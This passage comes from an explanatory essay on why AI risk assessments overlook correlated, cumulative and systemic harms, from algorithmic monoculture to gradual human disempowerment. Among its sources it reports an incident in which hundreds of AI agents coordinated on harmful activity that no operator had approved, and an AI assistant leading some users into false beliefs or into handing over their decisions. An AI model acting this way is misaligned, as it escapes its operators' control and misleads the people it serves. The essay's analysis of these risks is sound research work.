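| Loss of human agency | 4% | 64 | 16 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 123 | 40 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 36 | 7 |
| AI misalignment (AI that acts against human goals) | 2% | 38 | 10 |
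| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 9 | 1 |
| Power centralization | 0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 251 | 41 |

Federal documents often discuss the AI race, which the largest companies never acknowledged as a danger. But both the federal documents and the companies' records contain very little about multi-agent risks and power centralization. Hung and colleagues observe that gaps tend to occur where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

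The counts give a narrow bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order. The collection also leaves out most general laws, including competition laws that could restrain a dominant AI developer. MIT, which hosts the wider mapping project, warns that the AI classifier sometimes found coverage where a document merely used the language of governance, so the real counts for rarely mentioned risks may be even lower.

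An informal exercise on an online forum had a similar result. One person scored 21 prominent governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and several developers' safety frameworks, from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. The average was 0.64, and economic and systemic risks scored lowest, at 0.30. Because the scores are one person's, they add only a little evidence. The company study, the expert survey and the federal mapping are more careful, but they share several authors and one list of risks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

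### The company pays for little of the harm

The best-supported explanation for these omissions is that companies look mainly for risks to themselves. The surveyed experts rated how vulnerable each industry is to each risk and how responsible each type of company is for addressing it. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point of vulnerability on the five-point scale was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the responsibility ratings and what companies acknowledged. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, which few others are in a position to fix.

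Self-interest is still far from a complete explanation. Even companies in industries that the experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to mention it 77% of the time.

Annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show a similar focus. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of firms mentioning AI risks in these filings grew sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, to 43%. Legal and competitive risks dominate. Competitive risk here mostly means falling behind in the AI race, whereas the experts worried about the race's effects on everyone else. Many technology companies attributed harms to society to other people's misuse of AI and rarely mentioned their own part in developing it. This is partly because investors read these filings to learn what could hurt the company.

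A firm can have much less financial incentive to prevent a catastrophe than society does. As an invented example, suppose a software firm worth $50 million sells a product with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm to society is $1 million, but the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50. If it counted only its own losses, it would have no reason to spend more than $50 on preventing the disaster.

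Discrimination tops the list even though it mostly hurts people outside the company. It is also illegal in many settings, so the company may have to pay for it. This suggests that companies consider harm to others when a law gives them a reason to. Emissions reporting supports this reading. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues.

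### Writing a risk down can be costly in court

A company that records a danger and sells the product anyway has created evidence against itself. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented product safety cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They were more likely to award punitive damages, which punish the company on top of compensating the victim, when the company had systematically weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it, much as government agencies do. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi later reported that mock jurors again punished companies for such analyses, although the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

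In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published reply to the first experiment, MacCoun was unsurprised by the result and pointed to public anger at Ford, which had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an eleven-dollar safety change to its Pinto car.

These experiments show that a company's lawyers have a reason to worry, but they don't show that companies leave risks out of AI assessments as a result. They also involved hypothetical cases and American jurors, and the first was about car accidents. In filings for investors, the law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks, because shareholders can sue a company that concealed a material one. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* says only that legal liability "may" discourage firms from admitting to the limits or controversial effects of their AI.

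Fear of lawsuits explains some omissions better than others. A provider has good reason to worry about a memo saying its product could help someone build a weapon. It has much less to fear in court from writing that the product contributes slightly to the decline of human agency, because hardly anyone could prove that this product had injured them in that way.

### Nobody can trace one product's share

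In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the computer scientists Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu give three reasons accumulative harm is hard to see. The first is salience. People can picture a pandemic, and an investigator can copy and inspect a chatbot's dangerous answer, but a user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgment leaves no comparable record.

Attribution is also difficult. If a person becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Finally, measuring change over time takes more work than testing a single answer, which has a clear target and a repeatable way to score it. Researchers must choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. An average can hide harm to a group of users, while a search through many small groups can turn up patterns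 that are only chance.

Harm is harder to attribute to a particular product when many products are in use. Suppose older applicants find it harder to get jobs after most employers adopt AI hiring tools. The tools might be the cause, but so might a recession or the employers' own preferences. Even if an economist showed that the tools were responsible, it would be very hard to say how much of the harm each one caused.

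Concentrating on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents can lead assessors to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Li and colleagues call this error "trajectory neglect". They add that less visible harms aren't necessarily less significant. Low visibility is also not evidence that a harm exists. Their paper doesn't test whether assessors make this error.

The federal mapping fits the argument, since indirect and cumulative harms were among those the documents covered thinly. The company data fit less well. If vividness mattered most, companies should write a lot about AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which are frightening and easy to picture, but only 4% of the largest companies acknowledged them. Companies seem to leave out both sudden and slow disasters.

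### The evidence has not arrived yet

Assessors leave out some risks because they want proof that the harm has already happened. NIST, for example, limited its Generative AI Profile to risks with empirical evidence. The omissions partly fit this explanation. In the expert survey, experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, and companies hardly mention these three. Fraud and cyberattacks have long records, and roughly a third of the largest companies acknowledge each.

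Self-interest can explain why companies leave out the risk from competition between AI developers, but lack of evidence can't. The race is public, and companies discuss it with their investors, yet none of the 100 largest acknowledged it as a danger to safety.

An evidence rule is reasonable when past incidents are a good guide to future ones, as they are for house fires. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI systems change too fast for this, so the number and severity of past incidents aren't enough to predict future harm. The alternative is expert judgment, which has all the weaknesses of the survey above.

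### Risk grids round small probabilities away

Many organizations score each risk's likelihood and severity on a grid. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) write that these scores depend mainly on intuition and on how the assessor reads the case. They also say that AI teams often have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a high score can delay the launch or force the team to pay for more safeguards. They base this on general research on organizations and human bias, not on a study of AI assessments.

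A risk grid can fail to flag a catastrophic risk even when everyone using it is honest. For example, a grid might have five levels of likelihood and five of severity, which the assessor multiplies to get a score. Its lowest likelihood level might cover everything below one in 1,000, and its highest severity level every loss above $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss would then score 1 × 5, or 5 out of 25, which this grid labels "low". A one-in-2,000 chance of a $20 million loss would fall in the same two levels and get the same score, although its expected harm is $10,000 rather than $1 million.

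Now suppose that 10,000 different products each add a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate:

| | One product | All 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one such loss | 0.0001% | About 1% |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Result on the grid | 5 out of 25, "low" | Nobody scores it |

The 1% figure assumes that the products fail independently. Every assessor in this example followed the method correctly, but together they approved a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster without anyone deciding that the risk was worth taking.

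An assessor who skipped the grid and multiplied probability by consequence would have found the $1 million in expected harm. The product would still be worth selling if it brought its users $50 million in benefits, but not if it brought them $200,000. Either way, a regulator who collected the worksheets could add up the expected harm and reach $10 billion.

Nobody can measure a probability this small for a single product. By a standard statistical rule, a provider would have to observe about three million comparable products without a catastrophe to say with 95% confidence that the chance was below one in a million. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected harm would be $1,000 per product and $10 million in total. An assessor has no good way to choose between the two probabilities, so it is understandable that many would call the risk negligible and move on.

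Coarse grids hide tiny probabilities as a matter of arithmetic, but nobody knows how many real AI assessments miss a serious risk for this reason.

### The company cannot control the harm, or lacks the expertise to find it

It seems natural for a company to leave out risks it cannot reduce. Article 9(3) of the EU AI Act limits providers' duties to risks they can reduce, but this can hardly explain what companies around the world had published by early 2026, because those duties don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

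If companies left out risks because they had no control over them, they should at least mention the ones they are best placed to address. In the company data, they didn't do so consistently. This evidence is indirect and also imperfect, because the experts' responsibility ratings cover more than whether a company is able to act. Lack of control is still a believable reason for a small software firm that builds on someone else's model, but a poor one for the model's developer.

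Expertise is also scarce. Murphy and Matthews describe a healthcare organization that adopts AI for diagnosis. Its clinicians understand medical risk but not AI, and its data scientists have no training in risk management. To judge society-wide effects, the organization would also need someone who knows about labor markets, critical infrastructure or elections, and very few hospitals employ such a person.

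Among the 100 largest companies, only those in the information sector, which includes software and internet firms, acknowledged misalignment, multi-agent risks or loss of human agency. This could be because assessors miss risks they don't understand, but self-interest would explain it equally well, since these companies are also among the most exposed to AI. Most developers of general-purpose models didn't mention misalignment, though they surely have the expertise. A lack of experts therefore probably matters more for the buyers of AI products than for the firms that build the models.

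### A rival would sell the product anyway

Suppose the provider of a hiring tool notices that too many employers depend on the same model. If it withdraws its tool, its customers will buy a similar one from a competitor, perhaps built on the same model. The provider loses its business, and the shared dependence remains. So it may see little point in investigating the risk.

This reasoning can be correct for each firm and still lead all of them to a bad result. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among model developers, where one that slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive disadvantage while society gets most of the benefit. Some of the experts they surveyed named race pressure as a factor behind the most severe risks. Their answers are evidence that knowledgeable people believe the pressure exists, but they don't show that it changes what goes into a risk assessment.

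The argument is about what would happen if the provider withdrew. It has no bearing on whether the risk is real, so it gives no reason to leave the risk out of the file. It also assumes that the competitor's product is just as dangerous. If the provider can make its own tool safer at a modest cost, for example by letting customers switch to a different model, every sale it wins from a riskier competitor reduces the total danger.

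### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general pattern in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), using the example of a railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the travelers who had been avoiding it.

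Ithaca's travelers had each decided only how to make one trip, not whether the town should lose its trains. Kahn argued that when the market adds up the separate choices of a hundred consumers, the result may be one that the same hundred people would have voted against. He wrote that consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. As a test, he suggested asking residents how much they would have pledged each year to keep the service. If they would have pledged more than they spent on tickets, the market had failed to that extent.

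Hospitals that buy AI booking assistants could end up in a similar position. The clerks who can run bookings by hand are like the train, because they are slower and most hospitals need them only when something goes wrong. Each hospital saves money by employing fewer of them while the assistant works well. If enough hospitals do this, the training courses and temporary-staff agencies may close, and no hospital will be able to find the clerks it needs when something does go wrong. Kahn's test would be to ask every hospital what it would pay each year to keep those clerks available, which product-level assessments don't ask.

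Kahn's argument shows that sensible small choices can add up to an outcome nobody wants, but it doesn't show that purchases of AI products do. The AI case is also harder because many of the people who would suffer from a failure of AI products had no part in buying them, while Ithaca's travelers lost a service they used themselves. And no single AI company sees the whole market. The railway could count its passengers and see the total falling.

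## How can many small risks add up to a large one?

Small risks can add up by simple addition, through correlated failure, or by pushing a system past a threshold.

Small risks can add up simply because many uses do the same kind of harm, as with the 10,000 products that each had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Doubling the number of uses doubles the expected harm.

Correlated failure requires a shared cause. Correlation may not change the expected number of failures, but it makes them more likely to happen together, so a terrible year can follow many years with few failures.

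Past a threshold, each failure does more harm than the one before. Suppose the hospitals in a region can take urgent patients from two neighbors whose booking systems are down. The first two outages cause delays, but the third leaves patients with nowhere to go. One failure may also make another more likely. A hospital that takes in its neighbor's patients may become so overloaded that it has to turn people away too. (Slower feedback of this kind between the economy, culture and the state could do similar damage to a whole society.) The total harm can then exceed the sum of the individual losses, as Hacker and colleagues put it. To predict it, an assessor has to know how much spare capacity the surrounding institutions have left.

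### A thousand deployments with a 1% risk

Suppose 1,000 deployments of AI products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures that year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the failures are related.

If the failures are independent, the number per year stays close to ten. Its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and roughly 96% of years have between 4 and 16 failures. The chance of 100 or more in one year is about 1 in 10^64. If all the failures have one shared cause, no deployments fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the remaining year.

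Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often handle these with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction of each component's risk, called beta (β), comes from a cause that disables every component at once, while the rest is independent. If a tenth of each deployment's risk is shared, then:

chance of total failure = β × risk per deployment = 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% a year

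A typical year would have about nine failures, almost the same number as if failures were fully independent. Someone who watched these deployments for 20 years would have a 98% chance of never seeing the shared failure. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that failures are independent.

| | Independent | A tenth of the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 10 | About 10 | 10 |
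| Failures in a typical year | 4 to 16 | About 9 | 0 |
| Chance of 100 or more in a year | About 1 in 10^64 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the failures | 110 | 1,090 | 10,000 |

The last row adds a simple threshold effect by assuming that one failure alone does one unit of harm, but ten failures in the same year do 100. When a tenth of the risk is shared, the expected harm is then ten times as large, although the expected number of failures barely changes. A product-level assessment would record the same 1% risk in all three columns.

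For AI, the hard part is choosing beta. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can analyze a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its parts. A modern AI model doesn't divide into such parts, and its behavior can change with every new release. The paper recommends estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Even a rough band for beta would be informative, because a beta of only 1% still gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of total failure each year. The beta-factor model also assumes that the shared cause disables every deployment, but a real one might miss some, and others would have backups.

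### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software has already had a failure of this kind. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand, which took days.

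Each customer had bought CrowdStrike's software to make its computers safer, and on most days it probably did. The computers had different owners and did different jobs, but they all received the same update. The small share of machines affected understated the damage, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organizations that other people relied on.

The comparison fits AI products best when they run on a model that its developer hosts. An outage at the developer would affect all of those products at once, and a bad update could too. Some developers let customers stay on an older version for a while, which helps with a bad update but not with an outage. But a developer can often restore a hosted model centrally, without sending a technician to every office.

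AI agents could also fail together by doing something harmful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. More might have refused if the agents had been less alike, but the incident alone can't show that.

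### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, whereas their own rankings are independent. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

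Suppose the algorithm correctly ranks the best of three candidates first but wrongly ranks the worst one second. If both firms use it, the first hires the best candidate and the second hires the worst. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it might have picked the better of the remaining two.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the harm from two firms sharing a hiring algorithm can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though both would do better, on average, if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because better candidates are then left to hire.

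The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the two firms can end up about 4% worse off. In an example with three firms, the average quality of the people hired falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, they are better off sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. This theory therefore gives little reason to expect a catastrophe, but it does show that firms can all end up worse off even when each makes the right choice for itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such a loss could be hard to notice because it would involve no sudden failure.

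### People whom every system fails

An average error rate also doesn't show who the errors affect. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten great candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two have no job, but if each rejects a different two, everyone still has a chance somewhere.

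Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had earlier proposed a way to measure this:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

A value above 1 means the systems tend to fail the same people. To test whether shared training data raises this value, the researchers trained sets of models on German credit records and US census data. In some sets, all the models learned from exactly the same records, while in others, they learned from different records from the same source. Both kinds of sets were about equally accurate, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often.

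Sharing a model doesn't always make failures more alike. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models built on the same general-purpose model failed in less similar ways than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of one small dataset.

Toups and colleagues then studied the results of nine commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems tested had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

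Improving one system barely helped the people whom every system failed. When a system improved, the other two also failed on 27% of the cases it could have fixed, but on only 10% of the cases it did fix. A provider that tracked only its own accuracy would have seen steady progress and missed this problem.

Human judgment isn't necessarily more varied than AI judgment. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same errors more often than two AI models did, relative to the overlap expected if errors were independent. Replacing people with AI may therefore make errors less correlated in some settings. But the models' errors overlapped most on images of the darkest skin, a pattern the dermatologists' errors did not show.

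### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so buyers who choose models from different developers may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. With a larger set of models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

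Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buyers who all choose the best available models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of brands.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, around 20% got none. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were a poor fit for the job.

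There is a serious dispute about how to read such numbers. Models may agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard or misleading for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two sets of test questions and allowed for difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the 2021 theory, so this is partly researchers checking their own field.)

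But the correction can hide the problem it is supposed to measure. The analysis treats a question as hard if most models get it wrong. If nearly all the models have the same flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the flaw won't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

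When every system fails on the same patient or job applicant, the effect on that person is the same whether the case was hard or the systems were alike. The cause affects the remedy, though, because buying a different model won't help if the case is too hard for all of them.

Pairwise comparisons can also underestimate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models. On open-ended problems, including mathematics and coding, estimates based on pairs of models understated how often all the models failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. There were almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. Most real work is open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may give buyers too much confidence that another model will catch a mistake.

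None of these experiments measured a mass failure. They gave every model the same questions, whereas deployed models handle different cases at different times. Similar errors become a sudden, widespread failure only if the same trigger reaches many deployments at once, such as an attack that works on all of them or an event that none of their training data covered. Without such a trigger, the errors add up slowly and mostly affect the same people.

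### When a shared system is safer

A shared system can be much better than the separate ones it replaces, because a large developer can afford more testing than a thousand small firms and one repair fixes every copy. Suppose a shared model cut the yearly risk of failure for each of a thousand deployments from 1% to 0.2%, but all of the remaining risk came from one cause that would make them fail together. The expected number of failures would fall from ten to two. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, expected harm also falls by 80%. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm rises from about 110 times the harm of a single failure to 2,000 times. The choice between shared and separate systems therefore depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are, which firms can't learn from their own records.

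Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against several objections, mainly in hiring. They argue that a shared algorithm doesn't increase the number of people without work if the number of jobs is fixed, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list. Kim and colleagues' simulation supports part of their case. When firms had to fill their vacancies, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

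This argument works for hiring because when one applicant is turned down, another gets the job. It doesn't apply to outages, because when a hospital loses its booking system, nobody else gains one. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research, and their models don't include sudden shocks.

They take more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm will stop learning. If it underrates a good option early on, nobody tries that option or discovers the mistake. In their simulations, several separate algorithms found the best option more often than a single shared one. A small error can last for years this way, although they note that many online platforms deliberately try out options that look worse.

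### When errors cancel out

Combining many judgments can also reduce error. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates and got the best results from a single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates. But a pooled algorithm may be too expensive to build, and if it were built, every firm would depend on it.

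Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago. They had separate teams each write a version of the same program, hoping the versions would fail at different times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work found that using several versions could still be useful. AI-written programs also tend to fail together. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues combined five such programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given.

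A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Choosing the models carefully helps a little. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models whose answers differed most in structure, and majority votes among them gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than majority votes among other equally capable groups.

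### When a large total is not a catastrophe

Even harms that add up may not amount to a catastrophe. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, which is above the threshold of one million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used in their expert survey. But hospitals and insurers deal with these deaths every day, and no country has collapsed because of them. The same number of deaths in a single afternoon would overwhelm emergency services. Any total for harm from AI products therefore needs to specify a period and a place, and to come with an estimate of how much harm the institutions there can absorb before they stop working.

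## Could ordinary AI adoption gradually disempower people?

AI products could also do large-scale harm while working as their buyers intended. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this could happen. The argument doesn't depend on an accident, an attack or an AI system that seeks power. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, it doesn't need a final shock either. Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

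### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and governments mostly produce things that people want, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason, given by Kulveit and colleagues, is that these institutions can't function without people. A firm needs workers, so it has to pay them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. An idea spreads only if people repeat it, so one that ruined everyone who believed it would soon stop spreading.

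This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI can do people's work and thinking more cheaply, the dependence weakens, and so do the deliberate controls. A strike has little force against an employer that doesn't need the strikers. People can still vote, but a government that taxes AI companies and runs its offices with AI loses less by ignoring voters.

Some institutions already reward work that is bad for people, such as making apps that users find hard to put down. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue these rewards more effectively than people do. Human employees also act as an unplanned check on institutions, since they may refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper.

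### Why holding back is difficult

A firm that sees the danger can keep its human staff, but its costs will be higher than those of competitors that don't. A country that holds back may fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. The balance can therefore shift even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that firms run mostly by AI start with 5% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while firms run by people grow by 2%. After 30 years the AI-run firms have about a third of the market, and after 50 years they have about 70%. The human-run firms never had to dismiss anyone. (The growth rates are invented.)

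When people lose influence in one part of society, they can also lose it in another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for favorable laws, which earn them more money to lobby with. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, popular opinion may shift toward giving AI more responsibility, and governments may follow. People who no longer earn wages may need an income from the state at a time when the state needs them less.

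The last step is that people can't undo the change. A useful test from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether people could take a task back in practice, rather than whether they have the right to. An organization may keep its legal authority and its off switch but no longer employ anyone who can do the work. It can avoid this by keeping independent backups and skilled staff, and by rehearsing the switch to them.

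### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of what happens, though they may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to get what they need, which could eventually include food and shelter.

An invented example shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose people direct all the spending in an economy worth 100 units. Decades later the economy is worth 1,000 units, and people direct 200 of them. They have twice as much money, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%. If AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land and energy until people's living costs are five times as high, the 200 units buy only as much as 40 did at the start.

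Citizens could lose influence over the state in the same way. A government they no longer direct might treat them well at first, but they might later lose any means of objecting to bad treatment. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at this extreme to "cattle in an industrial farm".

Relative disempowerment is not clearly a catastrophe on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anesthetic is in a similar position, and most patients do well. But the patient wakes up and can sue the surgeon, whereas people who had lost most of their influence could only hope the arrangement stayed good.

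### From one purchase to a loss of influence

A hypothetical benefits agency in an EU country has 200 caseworkers. In 2028 it buys an AI system that drafts decisions on claims, and a caseworker reads and signs each one. The system is high-risk under the AI Act, so the provider tests it for bias and the agency assesses its effect on claimants' rights. It passes both checks, and decisions become faster and more accurate. As caseworkers retire, the agency leaves most of the posts empty, and after eight years 40 remain.

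Each of these choices is sensible, and leaving a post empty doesn't change the product. But a minister who wanted to cut off a group of claimants unfairly once needed the cooperation of 200 people, some of whom would have gone to a union, a journalist or a court. The minister now needs only 40, who are used to signing what the system drafts. If many agencies, firms and armies reduced their staff in the same way, the people who work for them would lose much of their power to refuse orders.

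| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| The agency buys a system that drafts decisions | Observed: public bodies already buy AI tools |
| Caseworkers sign drafts without much thought | Observed among some chatbot users, in their private lives |
| Caseworkers get worse at deciding claims alone | Observed in one group of doctors |
| The agency can no longer work without the system | Conjecture, but easy to imagine |
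| The government pays less attention to staff and claimants | Conjecture |
| Losses across society reinforce each other and become permanent | Conjecture |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats general AI capability as the hazard, the displacement of human labor as the event, and lost autonomy as the consequence. This chain would be hard to record in a risk file because it begins with a product that works well. The paper notes that people may welcome the hazard for its benefits, which means much of the risk management has to happen later, in how society absorbs AI and whether people's needs are met.

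Timing is another difficulty. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. A pre-launch check may find no single answer very harmful, but it can't measure this influence, which grows after launch. The caseworkers might overrule one draft in five in the first year and one in a hundred by the fifth. The drop could mean that the drafts had improved, that the caseworkers had stopped reading them, or both.

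### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand their judgment to an AI assistant. It analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models filtered and rated the conversations, and in a validation test over 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

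Sharma and colleagues looked for three problems: a user forming false beliefs, letting the AI make moral judgments, or handing over personal decisions and actions. They mainly measured the potential for each, because a transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values or does next. They compare this potential for disempowerment to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Every such visit carries that potential, but it does harm only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interests.

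Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two were also between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a chatbot, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day.

They also found signs that some of this harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice or sent its words and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since most people don't return to a chatbot to report regret. They found no confirmed cases involving moral judgments.

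The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, and AI is replacing a lot of paid work there. The conversations where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates are therefore not the ones that matter most to Kulveit's argument about the economy.

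In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the models changed but the people who leave ratings may have changed too. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. If that pattern is general, a provider that relies on customer satisfaction won't detect this problem and could encourage it. But when the researchers tested an AI model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers very much.

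The study shows that some people already let an AI assistant decide personal matters for them, though this is rare in any given conversation. It examines individual conversations with one company's product, so it can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over the years. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* fairly cautions that advice is supposed to change what people think and do, so such change isn't harmful in itself.

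Sharma and colleagues measured people's control over their own beliefs and actions, while Kulveit and colleagues wrote about humanity's control over its institutions. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both papers. To connect the two subjects, Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams win while their human members mostly defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values with people still nominally in charge. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

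### Adoption, wages and skills

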